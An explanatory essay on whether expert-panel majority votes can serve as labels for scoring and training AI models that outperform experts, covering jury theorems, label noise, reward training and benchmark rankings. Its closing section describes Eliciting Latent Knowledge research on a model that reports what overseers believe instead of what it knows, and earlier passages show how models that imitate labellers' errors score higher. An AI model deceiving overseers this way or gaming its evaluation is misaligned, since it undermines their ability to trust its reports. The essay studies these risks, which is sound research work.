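# Can a majority vote of experts validly label AI outputs that exceed expert ability?

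## How expert votes become labels, and what it means for an AI to exceed the experts

An expert panel is a group of specialists who examine the same case and settle on one answer, which researchers treat as correct. Medical researchers have long relied on panels for conditions that no single error-free test can detect, such as dementia and heart failure. AI developers now also use panels to mark a model's answers right or wrong in medicine and other fields where only experts can judge. This practice becomes harder to defend once the model is better than the panel.

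Suppose five physicians and an AI model read the same case file. Four of the physicians choose a familiar diagnosis, while the fifth and the model choose a rarer one. Researchers use the physicians' majority answer as the label, so they mark the model wrong. Weeks later, a biopsy supports the rarer diagnosis.

The majority label is the answer that most members of a panel choose and that researchers record as correct. A discordant case is one where the model's answer differs from the majority label. The biopsy is an independent reference, meaning a standard that does not rely on experts judging the same material the model saw. The pathologist examined tissue that neither the five physicians nor the model had. The pathologist can still misread that tissue, so the biopsy supports the rarer diagnosis without quite proving it.

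### Two uses of one label

Researchers use the label to score models. *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), a review of how to evaluate diagnostic AI, describes the usual method, which is to compare each prediction with its label, count the true and false positives and negatives, and compute rates from the counts. In its worked example, a screening test covers 1,000 people, 200 of whom have a confirmed heart disorder, and the test finds 160 of the 200, a sensitivity of 0.80. The calculation takes the 200 as given. If the five physicians were labelling cases for a study of the rarer disease, the model's answer would count as a false positive.

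"Accuracy" in such a study therefore means agreement with the panel, and some researchers define it that way explicitly. In *Taking a closer look*, a trial of an app for urgent care, diagnostic accuracy is the agreement between the treating physicians' diagnoses and those of a committee of three general practitioners. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, distinguishes accuracy from agreement and points out that a reader and an AI can agree while both are wrong.

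Developers also use the label in training. *The LEADING guideline* (Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues, 2025), a set of reporting standards for expert panels, lists the training of AI models among the reasons accurate panel assessments have become more important. In one common kind of training, each output receives a score, called a reward, that makes the model more or less likely to produce similar outputs in future. A simple scheme gives a reward of 1 when the answer matches the majority label and 0 when it does not, so the answer with the highest expected reward is the one the panel is most likely to vote for. The rarer diagnosis gets 0, and the model becomes slightly less likely to offer it for the next similar file.

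One such nudge does little harm. Whether the nudges add up depends on the kind of mistake behind the label. Voting tends to cancel random errors, which one expert makes and others are unlikely to repeat, such as misreading a laboratory value late in a shift. It preserves shared errors, which many experts make on the same kind of case, perhaps because they all learned the same rule of thumb. A four-to-one vote doesn't show whether one physician made a random error or four made a shared one.

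### How panels reach an answer

Five physicians would be a large panel for a diagnostic study. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen, Naaktgeboren and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 diagnostic studies that relied on panels. Of the 63 that reported a panel size, 29 used two members, 18 used three, and none used more than nine. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Kellerhuis, Jenniskens, Kusters and colleagues, 2025) covered 318 studies and found a median of three experts per panel, with five or more in about 13% of the studies. In 97 of the 318, the test being evaluated was a software tool, a category that includes AI.

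Most panels in the older review did not take a simple vote either. Bertens and colleagues counted 51 studies in which the panel decided in a joint meeting and 17 in which researchers combined the members' separate assessments into a majority decision. In a meeting, one member can point out what the others missed, but a confident member can also sway the others. Bertens and colleagues say this mutual influence could help or harm, and think more research is needed to tell which procedure is better.

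Two studies show how widely the procedures can differ. In *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections*, three physicians labelled each patient without seeing one another's labels, to guard against group pressure and dominant personalities, and any two matching labels decided the case. In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, five clinicians discussed each image until they were unanimous. The researchers kept no individual ratings, so readers can't tell whether any clinician began with a different diagnosis. They counted the model's diagnosis as incorrect whenever it differed from the consensus, and the panel then sorted the incorrect diagnoses into plausible and not plausible. Under that procedure, the rarer diagnosis in the five-physician case might have been judged plausible, but it would still have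 been counted as incorrect.

A majority vote needs a rule for ties. Bertens and colleagues advise an odd number of panel members when the process includes voting, which prevents ties between two options but not a split of two, two and one among three diagnoses. *BV score differentiates viral from bacterial-viral co-infection in adenovirus PCR positive children* used two or three pediatricians per patient. When there were only two, it counted the discharge diagnosis as a third vote, and when no majority emerged, it labelled the patient "indeterminate". That label accurately reflects the lack of a majority, but if researchers then leave such patients out of the score, the score covers only the cases on which experts could agree.

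The alternative to a tie rule is adjudication, a second stage in which experts discuss or re-examine the cases they disagreed on. Bertens and colleagues found that, of the 17 studies that combined separate assessments, ten settled disagreements by discussion, four called in another expert and one averaged the members' scores. Adjudication would give the fifth physician a chance to argue for the rarer diagnosis. It would not help on a file where all five had made the same mistake, because only cases with disagreement go to the second stage.

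Researchers also have to decide what the panel sees. In nearly all of the studies in the 2013 review, panel members worked from written summaries, and only nine studies also gave them raw results such as the original images. Sometimes members saw the result of the test being studied. Bertens and colleagues warn that members may then give that result too much weight, which inflates the test's apparent accuracy, but that withholding it can make the panel's own diagnosis worse. Two studies handled this by having the panel decide twice, first without the result and then with it. The choice is harder when an AI might be better than the panel, because experts may defer to the model's answer if they see it but can't learn from it if they don't.

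Published studies often don't report these choices. In the 2013 review, 67 of the 81 studies omitted key information about the panel, and only ten compared the panel's diagnoses with those from another method. When Eijsbroek and colleagues checked 30 articles from 2022 and 2023 against their own guideline, most reported nothing about how valid the panel's assessment was or how consistently the experts rated. According to *Evaluating the performance of a video expert panel in assessing respiratory rate*, no established guidance exists on the best way to form and use a panel, although the World Health Organization has a procedure for training panels that read children's chest radiographs.

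Tejani, Klontzas, Gatti and colleagues (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, ask authors to write "reference standard" instead of "ground truth" or "gold standard". A reference standard is whatever researchers treat as the truth when they score a test, a model or a person. Tejani and colleagues argue that "ground truth" suggests someone knows the absolute truth, whereas a biomedical label may be uncertain. They trace the phrase to meteorology, where it means an observation made on the ground rather than by a remote sensor. In that sense, the biopsy is closer to ground truth than the vote, because the five physicians worked from the same file as the model.

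In principle, researchers can also replace a reference standard. *When and how to replace a new reference standard* (2026), a review of published attempts, found only thirteen relevant studies and identified a need for formal guidance.

### What "better than the experts" can mean

The biopsy shows that the majority label in the example was probably wrong. The model could have exceeded the four physicians who set that label in at least three senses, and the biopsy does not show which one applies.

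The other four physicians may have been unable to produce the answer but able to recognise it. In that case, the rarer disease did not occur to them, but they change their votes when the fifth physician points to a symptom that the familiar diagnosis cannot explain. People are often in this position with a proof or a crossword clue. The panel had the judgment needed to label the case correctly, but the first vote did not draw on it. Adjudication could correct the label, and so could showing the panel the model's answer with its reasons.

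Or the four may be unable to recognise the correct answer, and still vote for the familiar diagnosis, even after a week with the medical literature and the model's explanation. Perhaps the model's answer depends on a pattern across many thousands of files that no physician has described. The panel cannot distinguish this model from one that is fluent and wrong. Adding more physicians with the same training would only make the wrong label look more reliable. The file contains the information that settles the case, but extracting it requires a method other than the panel's vote.

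It may also be that nobody could have confirmed the answer from the information then available, because the file fits both diseases and only a tissue sample can distinguish them. In that case, the four physicians may have judged well. If seven in ten patients with such a file have the familiar disease, it was the sensible diagnosis, even though it was wrong for this patient. The model may have been lucky, or it may have estimated the probability of the rarer disease better than any physician could. One biopsy can't show which, so we would need to compare how often the model and the panel are right over many cases.

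A model might, for example, beat the panel on rare diseases and do worse on common ones, so knowing that it exceeds physicians overall isn't enough to tell who is right about a particular case.

### What a valid label would have to do

"Valid" can also mean different things. Eijsbroek and colleagues use it for how well an assessment measures what it is meant to measure. Applied to a majority label, it most naturally means that the label is usually true. That may be enough for a researcher who wants a rough estimate of how common a disease is.

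Someone choosing between two models needs the labels to rank them in the right order, which is a different property. Take cases with two possible answers. Let *a* be the share of cases a model truly gets right and *c* the share of labels that are true, and assume that the model's mistakes have nothing to do with the panel's. The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured score is

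*ac* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*).

When *c* = 0.8, one label in five is false. A model that is right on 90% of cases then scores 0.74, and one that is right on 95% scores 0.77. Both scores are far below the models' true accuracy, but the better model still scores higher. Under these assumptions, it will do so as long as more than half the labels are true.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that mistakes are unrelated. A model that always reproduces the panel's answer, including its mistakes, scores 1.00 on the same labels but is right in 80% of cases, while a model that is never wrong scores 0.80. Labels that are usually true can therefore rank a worse model above a better one if the worse model shares the panel's errors.

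Labels are suitable for training if rewarding a model for matching them moves it towards the truth. If the labels contain only random errors, the true answer still receives the most reward over many similar cases, so the model gradually moves towards it. If the experts share an error on some kind of case, the reward pushes the model towards the same wrong answer every time. Labels may rank a dozen weak models correctly, because those models mostly fail on cases the panel finds easy, but still teach a strong model the panel's shared errors on hard cases.

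One person can therefore be right to call a dataset's majority labels valid because most of them are true, while another is right to call them invalid because training on them would stop a model from improving. Their remaining disagreements are largely about facts: how often experts make the same mistake on the same case, whether the model or the panel is usually wrong when they disagree, whether the four physicians would have changed their votes if they had seen the rarer diagnosis and the reasons for it, and how many cases can get something like the biopsy soon enough to replace the vote.

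## The case for trusting the majority

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about juries that remains the main reason to trust a panel's vote over one member's opinion. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. Under those assumptions, a larger group's majority vote is more likely to be right than a smaller group's, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

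The arithmetic is easy to check for three physicians who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. For any odd number *n* of voters who are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

Σ *C*(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

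where the sum runs over every *k* above *n*/2 and *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. The formula gives these values:

| Each voter is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 10% |

The last row mirrors the 70% row. When voters are usually wrong, adding more of them makes the majority worse.

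The margin of a vote also indicates how likely the majority is to be right. Suppose the five physicians who read the same file are each right 70% of the time, make independent errors, and are choosing between two equally common diseases. Each vote for a diagnosis multiplies the odds in its favour by 7/3. In a four-to-one vote for the familiar diagnosis, the dissenting vote cancels one of the four, which leaves odds of (7/3)³, or about 13 to 1, a 93% chance that the diagnosis is right. After a three-to-two vote the chance is only 70%, the same as for one physician's opinion. The familiar disease is in fact the more common one, so 93% is an underestimate. Someone who had only the votes would have been sensible to record the familiar diagnosis, even though the biopsy later indicated the other disease.

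### Pooled diagnoses in practice

Real physicians don't satisfy Condorcet's assumptions exactly, so it matters whether voting still helps them when researchers check the result against something other than the vote. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) uses data from 101 radiologists who had independently read a set of 182 mammograms. The researchers knew which of the women had cancer. On average, a radiologist recalled 76% of the women with cancer for further tests, and 34% of the women without it.

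Wolf and colleagues drew groups of up to 15 radiologists at random, thousands of times, and let the majority decide whether to recall each woman. Larger groups recalled more of the women who had cancer and fewer of those who didn't. A single radiologist can usually improve one of those rates only by worsening the other. The majority also beat the best radiologist in its own group, and groups of nine achieved most of the gain.

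The researchers also varied the number of votes needed for a recall. When they held false alarms at about the level of a single radiologist, groups of five caught 86% of the cancers, a large improvement on the single radiologist's 76%. If the radiologists' errors had been fully independent, a plain majority of five would have caught 91% with fewer false alarms.

The same five researchers and several others then studied when pooling works, using decisions about breast and skin cancer (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2016, *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*). The data covered more than 20,000 diagnoses by more than 140 doctors, according to *Diagnoses*, the Max Planck Society's account of the study for general readers. The group could beat its best member only when the doctors were about equally accurate. When their accuracy differed too much, following the best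 doctor was better than taking a vote.

That finding could count against the panel, because if a model is far more accurate than any of the physicians, its diagnosis is a better guide than their vote. But people can follow the best diagnostician only if they know who it is, and Kurvers and colleagues knew because they could score each doctor's past diagnoses. Researchers labelling new cases often have no such record for their panel, let alone for a new model. Counting every vote equally is a reasonable rule when nobody can rank the voters.

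Pooling also seems to help with diagnosis, where there can be dozens of candidate answers, unlike the yes-or-no decision to recall a patient. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) combined physicians' separate lists of possible diagnoses for online cases into one weighted list. Groups as small as two outperformed individual physicians, and accuracy rose with group size up to nine. Groups of non-specialists also outperformed individual specialists. This is only indirect support for majority labels, because a weighted list keeps more information than a vote does.

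*Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard et al., 2024) tested something closer to a plain vote, in which the most common diagnosis wins even if it has less than half the votes. The researchers formed simulated groups from 260 general practitioners who had diagnosed nine written cases and 30 who had seen twelve actors playing patients. The vote was more accurate than the average practitioner, and its advantage grew with group size. But there were only 21 cases, so the size of the gain may depend a good deal on which ones the researchers chose.

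### When no other rule would do better

A group can be more accurate than its members and still waste some of the information in their votes. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2026) works out when this happens by comparing the majority vote with the best possible rule. That rule chooses the most probable answer given the votes, and it requires knowing exactly how often the annotators err and how common each answer is.

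Their simplest result covers questions with two answers and annotators who all err at the same rate *e*, which is below one half and the same for both answers. If *v* is the share of cases for which the first answer is true, the majority vote agrees with the ideal rule on every case exactly when

*e* < *v* < 1 − *e*.

In other words, each answer has to be more common than mistakes. If physicians err 30% of the time, nobody can improve on their majority vote as long as each of the two diseases accounts for more than 30% of the cases.

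Rare diseases fall outside that range. Suppose the rarer disease accounts for 10% of cases. Its odds start at 1 to 9, and a three-to-two vote in its favour raises them only to about 1 to 4, so the ideal rule would still choose the familiar disease. It would switch only if at least four of the five physicians voted for the rarer one. Under these assumptions, a plain majority therefore accepts rare diagnoses too readily. The ideal rule would not help the fifth physician, whose single vote would then fall short of four votes rather than three.

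Purificato and colleagues also made this comparison on crowdsourced data. In one dataset with two equally common categories, individual annotators were right 64% of the time. The majority of about twenty labels per item was right 94.2% of the time, the same as their estimate of the ideal rule's accuracy. In another dataset, 78% of the items belonged to one category and the annotators were not much better than chance. The majority was right 74% of the time on that dataset, compared with 78% for the ideal rule.

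"Optimal" here means that no other way of combining the same votes would do better, but the resulting labels can still be poor. In one simulation by Purificato and colleagues, the majority matched the ideal rule exactly and was wrong on more than a fifth of the items. The main proofs also assume that, for a given true answer, the annotators' errors are independent, so they don't cover mistakes the whole panel shares. Within those limits, the result counters the common complaint that a vote is too crude. The researchers add that the usual alternatives, such as paying for more senior experts, are very slow and expensive and still leave human uncertainty in the labels.

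### How a model can outgrow its labels

The argument so far is that a panel is better than its individual members. Defending majority labels requires a further step, because the model is supposed to be better than the panel.

Suppose a panel labels 1,000 patients who have the same disease and very similar files. It labels 700 correctly and 300 incorrectly, and the mistakes are random, so nothing in a file indicates whether its label is correct. A model in training gets a reward of 1 whenever it matches the label. If it always gives the true answer, its average reward is 0.70. If it imitates the panel by giving the wrong answer 30% of the time, it matches only when it and the panel are both right or both wrong, and its average reward is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The model earns the most by always giving the true answer, so it ends up right about all 1,000 patients even though only 700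 of the labels were correct.

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Who Said What* (2018), using images of handwritten digits, whose true labels are known. They trained a small neural network on 50,000 images after replacing some of the labels with random wrong digits. The network misread 1.01% of new images when every training label was correct and 2.29% when half were wrong.

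Even when 80% of the labels were wrong, the network misread only 8.23% of new images. It could still learn the right answers because the errors were spread over the nine other digits. An image of a 7 was labeled "7" about 20% of the time and each other digit about 9% of the time, so "7" was still the most common label for images of 7s. The main effect of the errors was to increase the amount of data needed. Guan and colleagues calculated that 60,000 labels of this quality should be as useful as about 1,150 correct ones, and in their experiment the labels were as useful as about 1,000.

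The same paper applied the idea to photographs of the retina, which doctors grade for damage caused by diabetes. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade only 55% of the time, and a doctor who regraded an image later repeated the first grade 71% of the time. This inconsistency within individual doctors suggests that the labels contained a lot of random error. A network trained on the doctors' average opinion was wrong on 23.8% of test images. Guan and colleagues reduced that to 20.6% by training the network to predict each doctor's grade separately and then weighting the predictions. Three retina specialists had settled the test grades by discussion, so the experiment could show that a network got closer to the specialists' judgment, but not that it surpassed them.

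Random digits are an easy case, because no real labeller errs that way. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a real labeller's mistakes by training strong language models on answers from weaker ones. The strong models consistently did better than their weak teachers. In one experiment the teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, an early language model, and the student was GPT-4, then the company's strongest. The researchers added a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to stay confident when it disagreed with a label, and on language tasks it came close to the level of GPT-3.5, the generation in between.

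This result is encouraging for anyone training a model on labels from less capable people, but Burns and colleagues found that, without extra techniques, the strong models fell well short of what they could do with correct labels. They also warned that a future model might copy human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's, because it will have learned from human writing how people tend to think. A physician's habitual error is probably easier for such a model to predict than a wrong digit that a computer chose at random.

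### Practical reasons to keep the vote

One reason to use majority labels, even for someone who finds the statistics unconvincing, is accountability. The physicians on a panel have names and qualifications, and other people can ask them to explain a label or point out a conflict of interest. If a developer replaced their label with the model's answer, only people who benefit when the model scores well would be left to answer for it. Although accountability doesn't make a label true, it makes a false label easier to trace if researchers keep the individual votes.

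The burden of proof also falls on a new system. The example of the five physicians makes the model look good because the biopsy supported its answer. But any file has one correct diagnosis and many incorrect ones, so when a system has no track record, most of its answers that several trained readers didn't choose will be wrong. A good record would change that estimate, but someone has to establish it using cases where the correct diagnosis is known from another source. If a developer instead changed the label to match the model every time they disagreed, the model's measured accuracy would rise to 100% without the model improving.

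Majority labels are also easier to get than biopsy results. The biopsy in the example took weeks, and many patients never have one because physicians don't take tissue without a good reason. Three physicians can read a file in an afternoon. For many cases, the realistic alternative to a majority label is one physician's opinion or no label.

Experts on a panel can also use the AI's help before they vote. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*, asked 32 pathology professionals to find dividing cells in images of brain tumours with the help of an AI system. The doctors who set the reference standard could consult an antibody test that marks such cells. When one pathologist worked with the AI, 82% of the cells they marked as dividing were correct, and they found 82% of all the dividing cells. The majority vote of three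 AI-assisted pathologists raised those figures to 90% and 84%. The majority was better than one pathologist at accepting the AI's correct suggestions, and better by a wider margin at rejecting incorrect ones. These participants could judge a suggested cell by looking at it, which is harder to do with a diagnosis that rests on a pattern no physician knows.

### The condition on which the case depends

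A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters who never speak still see the same evidence and have often learned the same methods. If the five physicians' file contains a misleading laboratory result, it may mislead all of them. Condorcet's formula doesn't account for these shared errors.

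Theorists partly repair the argument by treating each kind of case separately. Among files with the same misleading laboratory result, the remaining differences between physicians may be close to random, so independence becomes plausible again. But the argument then requires a stronger assumption, known as conditional competence, that each voter is right more than half the time on every kind of case, not just on average. The Encyclopedia notes that dividing the cases more finely makes independence more believable but also makes it harder to believe that no division contains cases that fool most people.

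Suppose, for example, that 90% of files are ordinary and each physician is right about them 80% of the time, while the other 10% are misleading and each physician is right about them only 30% of the time. Each physician is then right 75% of the time overall, and Condorcet's formula would predict that a majority of five is right 90% of the time. The majority is actually right on 94% of the ordinary files and 16% of the misleading ones, or 86% overall. Adding physicians never raises overall accuracy much above 90%, and on the misleading files each added pair makes the majority less likely to be right.

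A model trained on those majority labels will learn the most common label for each kind of file, if it has plenty of cases and can distinguish the two kinds. It will be right on all of the ordinary files and wrong on all of the misleading ones, so its accuracy will be 90%, about four percentage points higher than the panel's. More labels from the same panel would not improve it further, because they would only reinforce its remaining mistakes.

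The argument for the majority therefore holds only if the panel is right more often than wrong on every kind of case the model can recognise. With more than two possible answers, the correct one only has to be the panel's most common label, as it was for the digits. The model's ability to recognise these cases matters because a weak model may not detect what makes a file misleading. It may then apply the rule it learned from ordinary files and get the misleading ones right despite their labels. A stronger model can detect the difference and learn the panel's mistake as an exception, so it may need more accurate labels than its predecessor did.

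Researchers can't tell from the votes alone whether physicians are right more than half the time. On a two-answer question, physicians who are each right 70% of the time will split about 70 to 30, and so will physicians who are each right 30% of the time, but the second group's majority will be wrong. To tell the two groups apart, researchers would need biopsies or some other independent reference for at least a sample of the cases.

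## The case that majority labels mark correct answers wrong

When the panel's majority is wrong about a case and the model is right, the majority label marks the model's correct answer as a mistake. This happens more often to better models. Suppose the majority is right on 80 of 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and the model's mistakes are unrelated to the panel's. A model that is right 70% of the time will have correct answers marked wrong on about 14 of the 20 cases the panel got wrong, and a perfect model will have them marked wrong on all 20.

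### How much credit a good model loses

The formula given earlier for a model's measured score assumes that its mistakes have nothing to do with the panel's. If *a* is the model's accuracy and *q* the panel's, some algebra puts *a* in a single term:

*aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*) = (1 − *q*) + *a*(2*q* − 1).

In reply to the penalty, the defenders point out that better models score higher if *q* is above one half, because 2*q* − 1 is then positive. At *q* = 0.8, every ten points of true accuracy add six points to the score.

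Defenders can add that anyone who knows *q* can undo the penalty. For example, a model that is right on 90% of cases scores 0.74, and subtracting 0.2 and then dividing by 0.6 gives back 0.90. Because the scale is compressed, researchers need nearly three times as many cases to tell two models apart, but they can collect them.

*q* is harder to determine. Condorcet's theorem gives a figure only if the experts' errors are independent. Otherwise, researchers have to check a sample of the labels against something better. *TamilEOT* (2026), which introduces a dataset for detecting when someone speaking Tamil on the telephone has finished a turn, did this and estimated that 97.1% of its test labels were accurate. It warned that a score much above that would mean agreeing with the labellers' errors. Its best model scored 86.13%, so label quality was not yet limiting its score. The estimate was rough,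 since it came from 197 clips judged by one listener, who turned out to be wrong about three of them.

The warning follows from the formula because no model can score higher than *q* when *q* is above one half and errors are independent. If a model does score higher than *q*, it must share some of the labellers' mistakes.

### How shared mistakes break the ranking

As noted earlier, a model that copies the panel can outrank one that is never wrong. A model that copies only some of the panel's mistakes can do so too, as this table shows for a panel that is right on 80% of cases:

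| Model | True accuracy | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 80% |
| Independent errors | 90% | 74% |
| Independent errors | 70% | 62% |
| Repeats half of the panel's mistakes and adds a few of its own | 86% | 86% |
| Copies the panel, mistakes included | 80% | 100% |

The full imitator ranks first, although three of the four models below it are more accurate. The partial imitator, which ranks second, is right on 95% of the cases the panel gets right and half of the cases the panel gets wrong.

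The correction for *q* would give both imitators impossible accuracies, 133% and 110%, and so detect them, but it would miss a slightly weaker one. A model that is right on 85% of the cases the panel gets right, and on half of those it gets wrong, has a true accuracy of 78% and a measured score of 78%. The correction would raise the measured score to 97%.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows when a model's measured score is a lower bound on its true accuracy. This holds if, on the cases the panel gets wrong, the model is more likely to give the correct answer than any particular wrong one. With two possible answers, the model has to be right on more than half of the panel's mistakes, so a model that fully imitates the panel fails the condition because it repeats them all.

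The same researchers also derived a maximum for the average human annotator's accuracy. If one annotator being right doesn't make the others less likely to be right, that accuracy can't be much higher than the square root of the rate at which two annotators agree. When pairs agree on 64% of cases, for example, the average annotator is right on about 80% at most. A model whose minimum accuracy exceeds that maximum is more accurate than the average annotator, and showing this doesn't require knowing the true answers. Using this test, Xu and colleagues concluded that several models that judge a text's sentiment, or whether one sentence follows from another, were very probably superhuman.

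Certifying that a model beats the average annotator is a real achievement for expert votes, but it doesn't show that the model beats the panel's majority, which may be more accurate than the average annotator. The certification also depends on how the model behaves on the cases the panel gets wrong, which researchers can't identify from the votes. Xu and colleagues could check their assumptions directly only on artificial tasks, where a rule fixed the true answer.

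A model can make the same mistakes as the panel without copying anyone, if the same cases mislead both. On such cases each expert may be right less than half the time, and a majority vote is then less accurate than a single expert. If each expert is right 40% of the time, independently, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of nine only 27%. The term 2*q* − 1 becomes negative, so more accurate models score lower. Against the panel of nine, a perfect model would score 27%, a coin toss 50% and a model that is always wrong 73%.

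A test set usually mixes such cases with easier ones, so the panel's overall accuracy can look good. In the earlier example, where 10% of the files were misleading, the majority of five physicians was right on 86% of all files, so a perfect model would match 86% of the labels. A model that gets every ordinary file right and every misleading file wrong would match 93%. This worse model scores higher because the two differ only on the misleading files, where its answers match the labels more often.

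Weaker models differ mostly in how well they do on ordinary files, where the labels rank them correctly. A benchmark can therefore rank models correctly for years, then stop doing so once the best models have little left to gain on those files.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found a similar pattern in real labels, though not medical ones. They compared 34 image-recognition models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and estimated that at least 6% of its labels were wrong. Correcting the labels left the ranking over the whole test largely unchanged, which supports the defenders. But correcting them nearly reversed the ranking on just the photographs whose labels had changed. NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a small one, rose from last to first.

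One explanation Northcutt and colleagues offer is that larger networks are better at learning the systematic mistakes in the labels. They calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the whole test if correctable errors made up about 9% of it, up from about 3%. However, both networks' scores on the corrected photographs may be too high, because the researchers used ResNet-50 to flag suspicious labels and propose replacements. They did see the same trend among 13 models on a second image dataset.

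### Who is right when the model and the panel disagree

A discordant case leaves its reader to choose between the model and the panel. With two possible answers, one of them must be right. The model is right and the panel wrong on a share *a*(1 − *q*) of all cases, and the reverse is true on a share (1 − *a*)*q*. The probability that the model is right, given that they disagree, is therefore

*a*(1 − *q*) / [*a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)*q*].

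If a panel is right 80% of the time, a model that is right 90% of the time disagrees with the panel's label in 26 of 100 cases and is right in 18 of those, or 69%. A model that is right 70% of the time disagrees in 38 cases and is right in 14, or 37%. The model is right in more than half of the disagreements once it is more accurate than the panel.

The argument against majority labels applies mainly when the model is better than the panel, because most of the answers marked wrong are then correct. A weaker model also has some correct answers marked wrong, but most of its answers marked wrong are wrong, so it is reasonable to trust the panel when the two disagree.

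People who rely on the label may not notice when that point arrives. Suppose they take the 90% model's measured score of 74% as its accuracy. The model then looks worse than the panel, and putting 74% into the formula gives it a 42% chance of being right in a discordant case. They would side with the panel, even though the model's true chance of being right is 69%. To correct this mistake, they need evidence from outside the original vote, which is why some researchers have asked experts to re-examine discordant cases.

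The formula also treats every majority alike, although a narrow majority is less likely to be right. Suppose five physicians are each right 70% of the time, the two diseases are equally common, and all errors are independent. If a model that is right 90% of the time disagrees with a three-to-two majority, it has a 79% chance of being right. If it disagrees with a four-to-one majority, as in the biopsy example, its chance is only 41%. The model would need an accuracy of about 93% to be more likely to be right than a four-to-one majority.

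More answer options change these figures slightly. With five options and wrong answers spread evenly over the other four, two wrong answers rarely match, so the model gets credit for a wrong answer less often. The 90% model's score drops from 74% to 72.5%. The labels also become more robust for ranking, since they order models with independent errors correctly as long as *q* is above one fifth. When the model and panel disagree, both can now be wrong. The model is right in 65% of these cases, the panel in 29%, and neither in about 5%. Wrong diagnoses are seldom spread evenly, though. If one familiar disease accounts for most of the mistakes, the two-answer figures will be more accurate.

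### The same labels as a reward

Developers who train a model on majority labels build the panel's mistakes into its behaviour. Suppose that, for files like the one in the biopsy example, the model gives the rarer, correct diagnosis with probability *p* = 0.3 and the familiar one otherwise. Inside the model a number *z* sets this preference, with *p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), so raising *z* makes the correct diagnosis more likely. If the correct diagnosis earns a reward *r*₁ and the familiar one *r*₀, the model's expected reward is *pr*₁ + (1 − *p*)*r*₀. Training changes *z* in the direction that increases this expected reward, in proportion to its slope:

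*p*(1 − *p*)(*r*₁ − *r*₀).

When the panel rewards only the familiar diagnosis, *r*₁ is 0 and *r*₀ is 1, so the slope is 0.3 × 0.7 × (0 − 1) = −0.21. If each update changes *z* by exactly the slope, the first update lowers the probability of the correct diagnosis from 30% to 26%, and after ten updates it is about 9%.

A panel doesn't always make the same mistake on similar files. If it labels a share *q* of them correctly, the average difference between the two rewards is *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1. The same factor determined whether scores ranked models correctly. At *q* = 0.8, the average push on the correct answer is +0.126. It is about −0.14 on the misleading files, where the majority of five is right only 16% of the time.

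In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) studied how such pushes accumulate under a common method for training language models. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's reward counts relative to the others in its group. This rescaling changes the size of the push but not its direction. The outcome depends on whether a larger share of correct answers than of wrong answers earns a reward. If so, errors in the rewards only slow learning, and the model still converges on the correct answer. If the share is smaller, wrong answers come to dominate.

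Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by deliberately corrupting the rewards while training a small language model to write Python programs. Accuracy on new problems rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative.

This supports the defenders' argument that a model can become more accurate than its labels, but under the same condition as before. The mathematics applies to each question separately, so high average accuracy across a dataset does not prevent errors on the questions that the panel usually gets wrong.

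The damage can also be slow to repair, because the factor *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks as *p* approaches zero. Once the model gives the correct diagnosis only 1% of the time, even a perfectly accurate label pushes it back with a slope of 0.0099, about a twentieth of the slope that first pushed it away. If the model never gives the correct diagnosis, this kind of training has nothing to reinforce, as Rad and colleagues point out.

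### A model that predicts the vote

Two models can earn the same reward, one by working out which disease the patient has and the other by predicting which disease the physicians will name. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined this difference in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. They were concerned that a model might have information people need but give answers that reflect only what people already believe.

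They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a given series of actions. To forecast well, it has to keep track of what happens in the room, including whether a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. People see only the footage, so the researchers want to train a second part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on situations simple enough for people to label with confidence.

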